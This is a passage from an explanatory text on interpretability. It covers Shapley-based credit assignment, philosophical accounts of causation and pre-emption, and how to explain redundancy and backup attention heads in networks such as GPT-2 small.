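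The Möbius decomposition separates the two cases. It assigns an amount *m*(*T*) to every set *T*, so that the score for any set *S* is the sum of the amounts for all the sets within it:

*v*(*S*) = Σ *m*(*T*), summed over all *T* within *S*

*m*(*T*) = Σ (−1)^(|*T*| − |*S*|) *v*(*S*), summed over all *S* within *T*

For two components, the second formula becomes

*m*({*i*, *j*}) = *v*({*i*, *j*}) − *v*({*i*}) − *v*({*j*}) + *v*(∅)

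The result is 4 − 4 − 3 + 2 = −1 for A and B, −2 for the OR gate, and +2 for E and F. Researchers usually read a negative value as redundancy and a positive value as synergy, meaning the components add more together than separately. Interactions between removals have the opposite signs.

If all four components of the toy network share the credit, the non-zero amounts are 3 for A, 2 for D, 1 for B, −1 for A and B together, and −1 for A and N together, which sum to 4. The Shapley value splits each amount equally among the components involved, so A receives 3 − ½ − ½ = 2, D receives 2, B receives 1 − ½ = ½ and N receives −½. As with removals, we can't tell the backup B from the counterweight N by the interaction alone, because both have an interaction of −1 with A.

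In larger networks, the interaction between two components can depend on which others are present. The Shapley interaction index averages *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*S*) over all sets *S* of other components, giving each size of *S* equal weight. These averages may not sum to the components' total contribution. For example, if three components add 6 points when all are present and nothing otherwise, the index assigns 3 points to each of the three pairs, or 9 in all.

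*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proposed a variant that avoids this. Limited to pairs, it divides the 6 points equally, 2 to each pair, but it gives more weight to heavily damaged networks. When it scores a pair in a network of ten components, the formula given in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives the case where the other eight are all missing nine times the weight of the case where they are all present. *Faith-Shap* (2022) instead chooses the interactions that together best approximate the score for every set, and it reduces to the ordinary Shapley value when only single components receive credit.

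### Critical filters and harmful heads

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. Each filter produces one feature map. They replaced each missing filter's output with its average and used the network's accuracy as the score.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters left it unchanged. Removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. When filters were ranked by a derivative-based method instead, about twice as many had to be removed to do similar damage. For the four image classes reported, Shapley values also identified critical filters more effectively than removing filters one at a time did.

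Filters with negative values hurt performance. In a smaller network that classified faces as male or female, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%.

Ghorbani and Zou also trained this smaller network with dropout. Its Shapley values were closer to zero, and removing its most valuable filters harmed its performance less. Duplication would have this effect, since five interchangeable filters each receive a fifth of the credit. But removing the top 30 filters still destroyed its performance, so dropout hadn't made every important filter replaceable.

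In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) looked for harmful attention heads in XLM-R, a multilingual language model with 144 heads. They trained it on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then calculated each head's Shapley value separately for 15 languages. Removing the heads with negative values for a given language, which numbered between four and nine, raised accuracy in every language, by 1.59 percentage points on average. One head had a positive value for Swahili and a negative value for the other 14 languages.

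Using Michel and colleagues' derivative-based ranking to remove the same number of heads raised accuracy by only about 0.4 points on average, though it did equally well in Chinese and Hindi. That ranking doesn't distinguish heads that help from heads that harm. Removing a single head does show whether it helps or harms, but Held and Yang didn't test that method, so the gain may not depend on averaging over combinations of heads. On a second task, labelling parts of speech, removing 18 selected heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3%, so some of that gain didn't depend on the choice of heads.

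Both studies show that Shapley values can rank components usefully, but neither tests whether the values divide credit correctly. A method could identify the right ten filters and still misjudge how much each one contributed.

### Too many combinations

An exact calculation requires the score for every combination of components. There are 1,024 combinations for ten heads, 67 million for the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit, and about 2 × 10⁴³ for all the heads in GPT-2 small.

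Researchers therefore sample random orders. Ghorbani and Zou reduced the computation further by stopping an order once the network had lost so many filters that it failed, and by concentrating on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. In the smaller network, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of about 100,000, and the resulting ranking was almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.988). The method still requires a lot of computation. Held and Yang's calculation took several days on one graphics processor and used about 100 times as much computation as the derivative-based ranking.

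Interactions are harder to estimate because there are so many. A 100-word text contains about 75 million groups of five words. *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter and recovers them with techniques from error-correcting codes, which reconstruct a message from incomplete data. It needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a text of that length, and it can fail if many interactions matter. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that SPEX's developers have tested it on only a handful of datasets.

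Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by another factor of ten with *ProxySPEX*. They observed that when a large group of words has a strong interaction, smaller groups within it usually do too. Their method hides random sets of words, runs the model on what remains, trains decision trees to predict the results, and calculates the interactions from the trees. It works less well when a large group interacts but the smaller groups within it don't.

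They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three layers at a time. The score was accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history, with missing heads set to zero. At the pruning levels they tested, choosing heads with a model that included interactions preserved more accuracy than using a purely additive model or taking the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions were stronger in the deeper layers, especially between heads in the same layer.

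Heads in the same layer can't read each other's output, so any interaction between them must arise later. It may even come from how the output is scored. If a correct answer requires a margin of 3 points and two heads add 2 points each, neither head is enough alone, but both together are. The heads then interact positively when measured by accuracy, even though their contributions to the margin are additive.

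Which heads get credit depends heavily on the choice of score. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) credits attention heads for the variety of positions they attend to, measured by entropy, and subtracts credit when two heads' attention patterns overlap. A head could rank highly by this measure without affecting the model's answer.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express a model's internal state as a combination of a few features at a time. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) kept or removed sets of these features and measured how much of the change in behaviour came from interactions among them. They conclude that joint effects are comparatively simple to describe in terms of these features. Still, on five benchmarks, choosing features with a model that included pairwise interactions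 gave better combinations than using one that only added separate effects.

### Does the average answer a useful question?

A has a Shapley value of 1.5, but restoring or removing it changes the margin by 1 point if B is present and 2 points if B is absent. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that each of these amounts is the answer to a specific question, and that it isn't clear why their average should be a sensible summary. The paper is about a model's inputs, but most of its arguments also apply to components.

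Credit also depends on what counts as a separate participant. Suppose we divide B into two parts, either of which can do B's whole job. A's Shapley value falls from 1.5 to 1.33, and the two parts of B together receive 0.67 instead of 0.5, although the network computes the same thing as before. Researchers can therefore divide credit differently for the same network if some treat heads as the participants and others treat the channels within heads as the participants.

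Another problem is that the average includes networks that never occur in normal use. A component is equally likely to take any place in the order, so about half of the networks averaged for its Shapley value are missing more than half of their other components. If these damaged networks behave erratically, that affects the credit. Held and Yang stopped sampling when fewer than half of the heads remained, which makes the estimates more relevant to the working model. But the results are no longer true Shapley values and may not meet the three conditions.

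Researchers can also restrict the order in which components are added. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to count only orders in which causes come before their effects, but they object that the result depends on how much people know about those causes. This is less of a problem in a transformer, because the order of its layers is known. In the toy network, A would always come before B. This excludes the unnatural case of a network with B but not A, but it also gives A 2 points and B, the backup, none.

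Averages can hide opposite effects. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an input can be relevant to a prediction and have a Shapley value of zero, while an irrelevant input has a non-zero value. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes such results partly to the average including combinations that it should exclude. Head 11.2 in GPT-2 small comes close to the first case. Its effect on the margin changed from negative to positive when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, and the average of the two effects is only −0.06.

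Shapley values, like other ablation results, depend on what replaces a removed component's output. Ghorbani and Zou used averages, while Butler and colleagues used zeros. More sampling can't remove this dependence, because each replacement defines a different *v*(*S*).

### Separate scores for unique, redundant and joint contributions

A component that always adds half a point has the same Shapley value as B, which adds 1 point or none. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, propose three numbers in place of one. They measure what a component adds to every combination of the others, then calculate:

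- **unique contribution** = the least it adds
- **redundancy** = what it adds alone − the least it adds
- **synergy** = the most it adds − what it adds alone

The table applies these definitions to the toy examples, using the margin as the score and considering one partner at a time.

| Component (partner) | Adds without partner | Adds with partner | Shapley value | Unique | Redundancy | Synergy |
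|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (B) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B (A) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| either half of the OR gate | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| E (F) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| N (A) | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The three numbers distinguish the OR gate from E and F, which have equal Shapley values. But N has the same redundancy as B, and only N's negative unique contribution shows that it opposes the answer.

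Aghilar and colleagues argue that a single signed number for each pair is not enough for this purpose. Their proof uses three inputs that are each 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing two inputs gives no information about the output, so the error stays at ½ until all three are known, when it falls to 0. The Shapley interaction index nevertheless gives every pair a value of magnitude ¼. They report that the Shapley-Taylor index gives every pair 0. This is correct if the index also covers groups of three, but then it captures the three-way interaction by assigning the full ½ to the triple. If the index is limited to pairs, each pair receives ⅙. The example is therefore a good argument against reporting only pairs, but Aghilar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove a universal limit.

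They also tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the Mary-and-John circuit, replacing the outputs of missing heads with averages. The most redundant kind of pair was a duplicate-token head and an induction head, which both pass on the position of the repeated name. Induction heads and S-inhibition heads had the strongest synergy, as expected if one kind reads the other's output. Name mover 10.0 lowered the margin by 0.24 points when the other nine heads were missing, but raised it by 0.78 points in the best combination.

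Pairs of name movers had more synergy (0.27) than redundancy (0.17), although the paper describes pairs that share a role as mainly redundant. Head 9.6 had a unique contribution of −1.21 and a redundancy of 1.37, which Aghilar and colleagues call consistent with backup behaviour. But 9.6 is one of the three main name movers, and N shows that opposition can produce the same pattern. None of the eight documented backups was among the ten heads. The scores also depend on the most and least favourable combinations, so one unusual combination can determine a score.

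None of these methods can show which component was active in the intact network if they use only the scores for different combinations of components. Suppose X writes 2 points, and Y writes 2 points only when X is missing. The margin is 2 whether X, Y or both are present, so X and Y receive identical Shapley values, interactions and redundancy scores, even though X writes the whole margin when both are present. Researchers can see the difference only by examining what each component writes, for example with direct logit attribution.

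## Which component caused the output if others would have sufficed?

Suppose component X writes an output that its perfect backup, Y, would have written if X had been removed. Removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, but most people would say that X caused it, because X wrote it and Y wrote nothing. Philosophers and legal scholars have spent decades trying to define "cause" to fit this judgement. Their work is relevant to neural networks because removing a component is a test of whether it was a cause, and interpretability researchers already use one of the scholars' fixes for that test.

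### The simple test and how it fails

Under the simplest test, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. The philosopher David Lewis gave this test its best-known form in 1973. He compared reality with possible situations in which C is missing and as little else as possible differs (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). For a neural network, the comparison is a run with the component ablated.

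Lewis accepted that anything that passes this test is a cause, but not that every cause passes it. Two versions of a standard story show why:

- **Symmetric overdetermination.** Suzy and Billy throw rocks that strike a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw and also without Billy's, so by the simple test neither throw caused it.
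- **Pre-emption.** Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where it stood. The bottle would still have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test, although it plainly was the cause.

Lewis set the first version aside because people have no clear judgement about it. The second is harder to dismiss.

In early pre-emption, something stops the backup process before the effect occurs. For example, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second stands down on seeing the first pull the trigger. In late pre-emption, the backup process keeps running until the effect itself prevents it from finishing, as with Billy's rock.

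The toy network shows early pre-emption, because B writes 0 as soon as it reads A's output. In the closest equivalent of late pre-emption, the backup always writes its signal, but a later component doesn't use it while the main component is working.

### Causal chains

To repair his account, Lewis defined C as a cause of E if a chain of events connects them and each event depends on the one before. In the assassination, the link is the first assassin's bullet in mid-air. It would not be there if that assassin had not fired. If it had vanished in flight, the dictator would have survived, because the second assassin had already stood down. Lewis didn't allow "backtracking", so when we imagine the bullet vanishing, we leave the past as it was and don't infer that the first assassin never fired.

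The same reasoning works for A. Suppose the toy network's answer counts as correct only if the margin exceeds 2.5. Removing A leaves a margin of 3, so A fails the simple test. But A's 3 points are still in the residual stream after N and B have run. If we delete them at that stage, the margin falls from 4 to 1, because N and B have already written −1 and 0. The correct answer depends on those points, and the points depend on A, so A is a cause.

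Chains don't help with late pre-emption. Billy's rock is close behind Suzy's. If hers vanished at any moment before impact, his would still shatter the bottle, so no link in the chain passes the simple test.

### Sufficient sets

Another approach starts from what is enough to produce the effect. Under John Mackie's account, which the University of Idaho's *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004) sets out, a cause is at least an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit can't burn down a house by itself, but it can together with flammable material nearby. The short circuit is a necessary part of that sufficient combination, and the combination is unnecessary because the fire could have started in some other way.

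In the toy network, A and D together keep the margin above 2.5 whether or not B works, but D alone does not, so A is an INUS condition of the correct answer. B is also an INUS condition, even though it wrote nothing in the intact run, because D and a working B keep the margin above 2.5 whether or not A is present. We could exclude B by requiring that no other sufficient combination was in place, but that would exclude A too.

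The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a related test, called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set), for cases in which two people each do enough to cause a harm. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary member of some set of conditions that all actually held and were together sufficient for the harm. If both rocks strike at once, each throw is a cause, because each belongs to a sufficient set that doesn't include the other. If Suzy's rock strikes first, Billy's throw is not a cause, provided that any sufficient set containing his throw must also include an intact bottle when his rock arrives.

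Without that proviso, Billy's throw would pass the test, because his throw and his perfect aim at a standing bottle are enough to guarantee that it shatters. We include the proviso because we already know how his throw would have broken the bottle, so the test relies on the kind of causal knowledge it is supposed to provide. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) turned Wright's idea into a formal definition and gave conditions under which it agrees with Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's earlier definition.

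### Holding some variables at their actual values

The Halpern–Pearl definition describes a situation as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones by a known rule. This suits a neural network, where the rules are available in full. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest version. The fact that *X* has the value *x* is a cause of an outcome if:

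1. *X* really has the value *x*, and the outcome really occurs.
2. There is another value *x*′, and a set *W* of other variables, such that the outcome would not occur if *X* were *x*′ and every variable in *W* kept its actual value.
3. *X* contains nothing superfluous. (*X* may be several variables together, and no smaller group of them may meet the first two conditions.)

For the rocks, we need variables for who throws and for whose rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit first. Suzy's did hit first, so the variable for Billy's rock has the value "no hit". If we hold that value fixed and imagine that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. No choice of *W* makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw.

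In the toy network, each component can write either its usual amount or the amount it had in the other experiments: 3 or 0 for A, 2 or 0 for D, −1 or 0 for N, and 0 or 1 for B. The answer is correct if the margin exceeds 2.5.

| Change | Held at its actual value | Margin | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writes 0 | nothing | 3 | yes |
| A writes 0 | B at 0 | 2 | no |
| A writes 0 | N at −1 | 2 | no |
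| D writes 0 | nothing | 2 | no |
| N writes 0 | nothing | 5 | yes |
| B writes 1 | nothing | 5 | yes |

A is therefore a cause, although it fails the simple test. D is also a cause, and it passes that test. B and N are not causes of the correct answer, whatever else we hold fixed.

Holding B at 0 is the same as freezing it in an ablation experiment. Measuring the direct effect means freezing all the later components, whereas the definition lets us freeze any of them or none. This choice matters when a component acts through others. In Halpern's example, a variable switches on two others, either of which is enough for the outcome. The outcome depends on the first variable, but the dependence disappears if we hold either of the other two fixed. Similarly, if an early head's information reaches a network's output through two later heads that are each sufficient, a researcher who blocked one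 route at a time could miss the early head.

The definition also treats OR gates and AND gates differently. If either rock alone would shatter the bottle and both strike at once (OR), the two throws together are the cause, and each is only part of it. If it takes both rocks to shatter the bottle (AND), each throw is a cause by itself.

#### When freezing gives the wrong answer

In a case Halpern discusses, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives, and would also have survived if the bodyguard had done nothing. But if we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so by the definition the antidote caused the survival.

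A and N have some of this structure. A's output causes N to write −1, so one of A's 3 points only offsets that −1. Holding N at −1 leads to the same conclusion about A as holding B at 0, but for a worse reason, because it assumes that N would still write −1 without A, which is false.

Halpern's remedy is to ignore imagined situations that are much less normal than the real one, such as an assassin who adds the poison even though there is no antidote. This excludes too much for networks. A run in which A is missing and B still writes 0 also breaks B's rule, so a strict standard of normality would discard the evidence that A is a cause. The choice of what to freeze then needs another justification, such as an interest in what A wrote on this occasion.

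### Degrees of responsibility

A cause may be one vote among many or the vote that decided the result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, separate the two with a number:

responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on that cause. A variable that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before the result is 6–5 and one more switch would reverse it, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, *k* is 0 and each winning voter has a responsibility of 1.

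A tally of logits measures the size of each component's contribution, but it doesn't show the component's responsibility, which is how close the outcome was to depending on it. A winning voter contributes one vote whether the final margin is 11 or 1, and a component may likewise add 1 point at either margin. Chockler and Halpern suggest using responsibility to assess how well a system tolerates faults. If three parts could each do a job alone, each has a responsibility of 1/3, and the system survives the loss of any two.

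A component's responsibility also depends on how we remove it. If voters in an 11–0 election abstained instead of switching sides, ten would have to abstain before the remaining vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility would be 1/11. Setting a component's output to zero resembles an abstention, while replacing it with the component's output on a sentence with the names swapped is closer to a vote for the other side.

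In the toy network, D's responsibility for the correct answer is 1 and B's is 0. A's responsibility is 1 if we may hold B at 0 while removing A. If B must respond as it normally would, A becomes critical only after we remove B, so A's responsibility is ½. Chockler and Halpern find the same for Suzy, whose responsibility falls from 1 to ½ if we rule out situations in which Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses for no reason.

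A component's exact responsibility is usually impractical to compute in a large network, because it requires searching through combinations of other changes. Even deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete under Halpern's definition, so no known method is fast in every case. Removal experiments can still give a rough bound. In the pairs where Oskin changed the prediction by removing eight supporting components, at least one component must have become critical after at most seven others were removed, so by that count its responsibility was at least 1/8.

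Responsibility can't replace the tally, because it ignores the size of contributions. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, a porch that can bear 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They say each person has a responsibility of ½, but by their definition it is 1, since the porch would have held if either load had been missing. They propose weighting the variables so that the person with the larger load gets a higher score. This doesn't work here, because each load is decisive without any other change, so both people score 1 whatever the weights. They also note that the only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both score 1, and mention work on a definition based on the Shapley value that might distinguish them.

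### Mueller's challenge to ablation studies

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argued that interpretability research relies on the simple test without allowing for its known failures. The first failure is that the test misses redundant causes. Suppose two neurons each send a signal of 5 to a third neuron, whose output stops rising once its total input reaches 4. Removing either of the first two leaves the third's output unchanged, so a search that tests neurons one at a time would miss both.

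Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as pre-emption, and says that ablation would find the main component but miss the backup until the main one was gone. This is true only if the backup compensates partially. If the backup fully restores the output, removing the main component alone has no effect either, so ablating components one at a time misses both. Name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 small, which looked harmful when tested alone, is close to this case.

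The second failure is that dependence doesn't always carry over along a chain. A hiker sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks, and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder. (This is also an objection to Lewis's chains, which would make the boulder a cause of the survival.) The same thing happens in erasure. The margin depends on the later component, which depends on the earlier one whose output it cancels, but removing the earlier one doesn't change the margin. Mueller expects dependence to carry over mainly where all the information has to pass through a single bottleneck, and sees no reason to expect such bottlenecks at the level of heads or neurons.

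A search limited to components that affect the output can therefore leave out how intermediate results arise. An earlier study traced how Pythia-70M continues a numbered list with "4" after "3". The circuit it found included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no earlier features that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. In the new circuit, features for particular numbers fed into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences.

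Mueller doesn't recommend abandoning counterfactuals, since they are much easier to test in a network than in medicine or history. Instead, Mueller proposes using more varied text, testing components in combination, and inserting a component's signal where it is normally absent as well as removing it where it is present. Inserting a signal from the intact run is denoising, which misses B.

#### Does the argument apply to networks?

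Mueller considers the objection that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. The reply is that the missed components may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will consistently overlook the more redundant kinds.

Another objection is that the philosophical puzzles concern events that either happen or don't, whereas effects in a network come in degrees. Mueller replies that a redundant component can still have a misleadingly small effect, and that researchers usually turn their measurements into a yes-or-no answer by keeping only components whose effects exceed some threshold. This reply is persuasive for circuits, where a component is either included or left out, but less so for studies that report every component's effect and the interactions between components.

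Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in networks usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect. In later work on attention, Edin and colleagues found cases in which attention shifts between two positions holding similar information. These cases closely resemble simultaneous overdetermination, as when two rocks strike at once.

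The most direct follow-up is by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, but it isn't an independent check because Mueller is one of them. They expect overdetermination and pre-emption to be common, and recommend measuring the resulting interactions rather than trying to eliminate them, because the interactions provide useful information about a mechanism. Their results also complicate the comparison with pre-emption, because most of the backup heads that resemble name movers turned out not to be in reserve.

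### Where the comparison with rocks breaks down

Unlike a bottle, which is either whole or shattered, a margin can take any value, so we have to decide how large it must be to count as success. Halpern shows that the choice of threshold can change what counts as a cause. In his example, two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 80, only the first is. If it takes 50, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are.

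The toy network behaves in the same way. The table applies the modified definition with different thresholds for a correct answer.

| Correct if the margin exceeds | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | cause, by the simple test | cause, by the simple test |
| 2.5 | cause, if we freeze B or N | cause, by the simple test |
| 1.5 | cause, if we freeze both B and N | not a cause |
| 0 | part of a cause, with D | part of a cause, with A |

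The contributions are identical in every row. The last row uses the ordinary standard, that the answer is right if "Mary" scores higher than "John". By that standard A and D overdetermine the answer, even if no component compensates for another, because either contribution alone is enough. Most predictions with a comfortable margin are probably overdetermined in this way. The middle rows show how arbitrary a threshold can be, since D contributes 2 points in every row but isn't a cause when the threshold is 1.5.

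We could avoid thresholds by asking what caused the margin to be exactly 4. Lewis moved in this direction in 2000, when he proposed that a cause is something that influences how or when an effect occurs. A then passes the simple test, because removing it changes the margin from 4 to 3. But in a model with tens of thousands of components, nearly every one changes the margin by some tiny amount, so almost all of them would count as causes and we would be back to comparing the sizes of their contributions.

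Backups in real models also tend to contribute something even when the main components are intact, whereas Billy's rock never touches the bottle. Taken together, the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small make part of their possible contribution in normal operation, and the rest is pre-empted. The proportions differ from head to head. Head 10.2 is close to a pure backup, while head 10.10 is a minor cause of the answer in the same sense as D. Head 11.2 has no counterpart in the story, because it works against the answer "Mary" while the name movers are intact and supports it once they are removed.

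## What kind of explanation fits a network that compensates?

An explanation of how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" can describe the intact model well and still be wrong about what happens when researchers remove some of its heads. The table compares how well five forms of explanation predict the model's behaviour on the Mary-and-John task.

| Form of explanation | Intact output | Removing one head | Removing several heads | New kinds of prompt |
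|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with fixed roles | closely | poorly, if other heads respond | poorly without backups, usually well with them | partly |
| Tally of votes | exactly | direct effect only | only if every head that would respond is also gone | no, each prompt needs a new tally |
| Diagram of logic gates | right or wrong, but not the margin | roughly | roughly, within one gate | unknown |
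| Conditional account | yes | yes | yes, for the combinations measured | only if the kind of prompt is one of the conditions |
| One variable per function | closely | no | yes, for whole groups | sometimes the direction of the change |

A circuit with fixed roles works well until other heads respond to a removal. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit predicts joint removals better than their 13-head one because it includes the backups. But a backup's role depends on whether other heads are missing, so the larger circuit already contains part of a conditional account. Roles assigned on ordinary sentences also don't cover some new prompts. When Wang and colleagues repeated both names, the margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* found that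 the circuit can outperform the full model on other new prompts.

A tally of what each component writes adds up to the intact margin by construction, but it predicts that removing A from the toy network lowers the margin by 3 points, when the margin falls by only 1. It correctly predicts the effect of removing A, N and B together. They write 3, −1 and 0, and the margin falls by their sum, 2, because none of the remaining components responds.

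Logic gates predict how damage grows as researchers remove more connections. Chen, Yang and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small, 30 times for each component. In AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. In OR gates, removing one did little, and in ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. However, the mix of gate types found depends on the search method. A method that tests connections one after another found similar numbers of all three types, while one that adjusts all connections at once found far more ADDER connections.

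A conditional account describes what each component does given which others are present. In its fullest form, it is a table of margins for every combination of heads, which is closer to a record of measurements than an explanation. A formula can be much shorter. Erramilli's has just one interaction, between name movers and negative heads, and explains most of the variation in the margin. Copy suppression explains why those heads interact.

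The last form replaces a group of heads with a single variable for what the group does. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a model of this kind, based on the position and name signals that the S-inhibition heads pass on. It cites a formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to their data:

margin = 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

If we count a signal as +1 in an ordinary sentence and −1 when researchers reverse it, the formula comes close to the margins that Wang and colleagues measured:

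| Position signal | Name signal | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3.30 | 3.55 |
| −1 | +1 | −1.32 | −0.99 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.30 | −3.16 |

The formula summarizes the four heads well in two numbers, but it isn't an independent prediction, because the researchers fitted it to experiments of this kind. It also can't predict the effect of removing just one of the four heads.

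### Can several explanations fit one network equally well?

The five forms mostly don't contradict each other, because they summarise different things. A harder problem arises if two explanations of the same form meet the same standard but disagree. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

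Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit within it as if it were a separate network, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate that were consistent with its activations. The circuits averaged 536 valid interpretations each, about 45,500 in total.

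The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry it out. Many algorithms compute XOR. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check whether either input is 1 without the other. For neurons to count as a match, replacing their activations with those from another input had to change the output as the algorithm predicted. Two candidate algorithms had 159 perfect matches in total, with at least one each.

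Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

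Part of this abundance comes from a lenient standard. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers by itself, even if the full network would behave differently after the same damage. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would probably exclude many of the 85 circuits. But the matches between neurons and algorithms weren't unique either, even though they had to pass an intervention test. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest that an explanation should also have to account for the components it leaves out, which is where backups would be.

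### Different circuits, same computation

These networks are tiny, so the results may not carry over to language models. The study of Pythia models by Bayat Makou and colleagues provides evidence from larger networks. In their copying task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should then produce the target. They searched for circuits three times on words from each of four frequency ranges and three times on a mixture.

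Repeating a search changed the circuit almost as much as changing the words did. In the largest model, two circuits for the same range shared 38.5% of their combined connections, and two circuits for different ranges shared 36.6%.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with only the connections common to all five conditions, which gave about 12% accuracy in the largest model. Adding the connections found for only one range raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that range and by 73 on the others. The connections that had looked specialised were therefore almost as useful for words outside their range. On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", these kinds of connections were 94–99% as useful on other ranges as on their own.

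A method that can't detect specialisation would give the same result, so the researchers built a case where they knew it existed. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised answers on MLP layers. In those six, connections found for one rule gave no benefit on the other.

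The copying circuits are therefore good evidence of one mechanism with many possible descriptions, but weaker evidence that the model contains several independent routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their search is unstable and that several minimal circuits can do the same job, but they don't claim to have shown separate pathways in the model. A circuit can also be less complete than its list of components suggests. When the researchers kept all the chosen components' outgoing connections, instead of only the selected connections, the accuracy of the shared core rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

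### Is a group of heads with one function a single unit?

The case for grouping is that a function can stay the same while the components performing it vary. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that part of the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 medium carries out a more general procedure, copying one item from a list of options, and that the model uses about 78% of the same heads for a task about coloured objects. Function also seems to predict which components can replace each other, since Chen, Yang and colleagues found that OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role.

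Grouping components into one variable hides the effect of removing each one. In the toy network, A, N and B together write 3 − 1 + 0 = 2. If we treat them as one variable with a value of 2, we correctly predict the intact margin of 4 and the margin of 2 when all three are removed. But removing only A gives a margin of 3, removing only B gives 4 and removing only N gives 5, and we can't predict these differences from the group's total. Grouping the backup heads in GPT-2 small would also hide their differences, since they respond very differently from one another when the name movers are removed.

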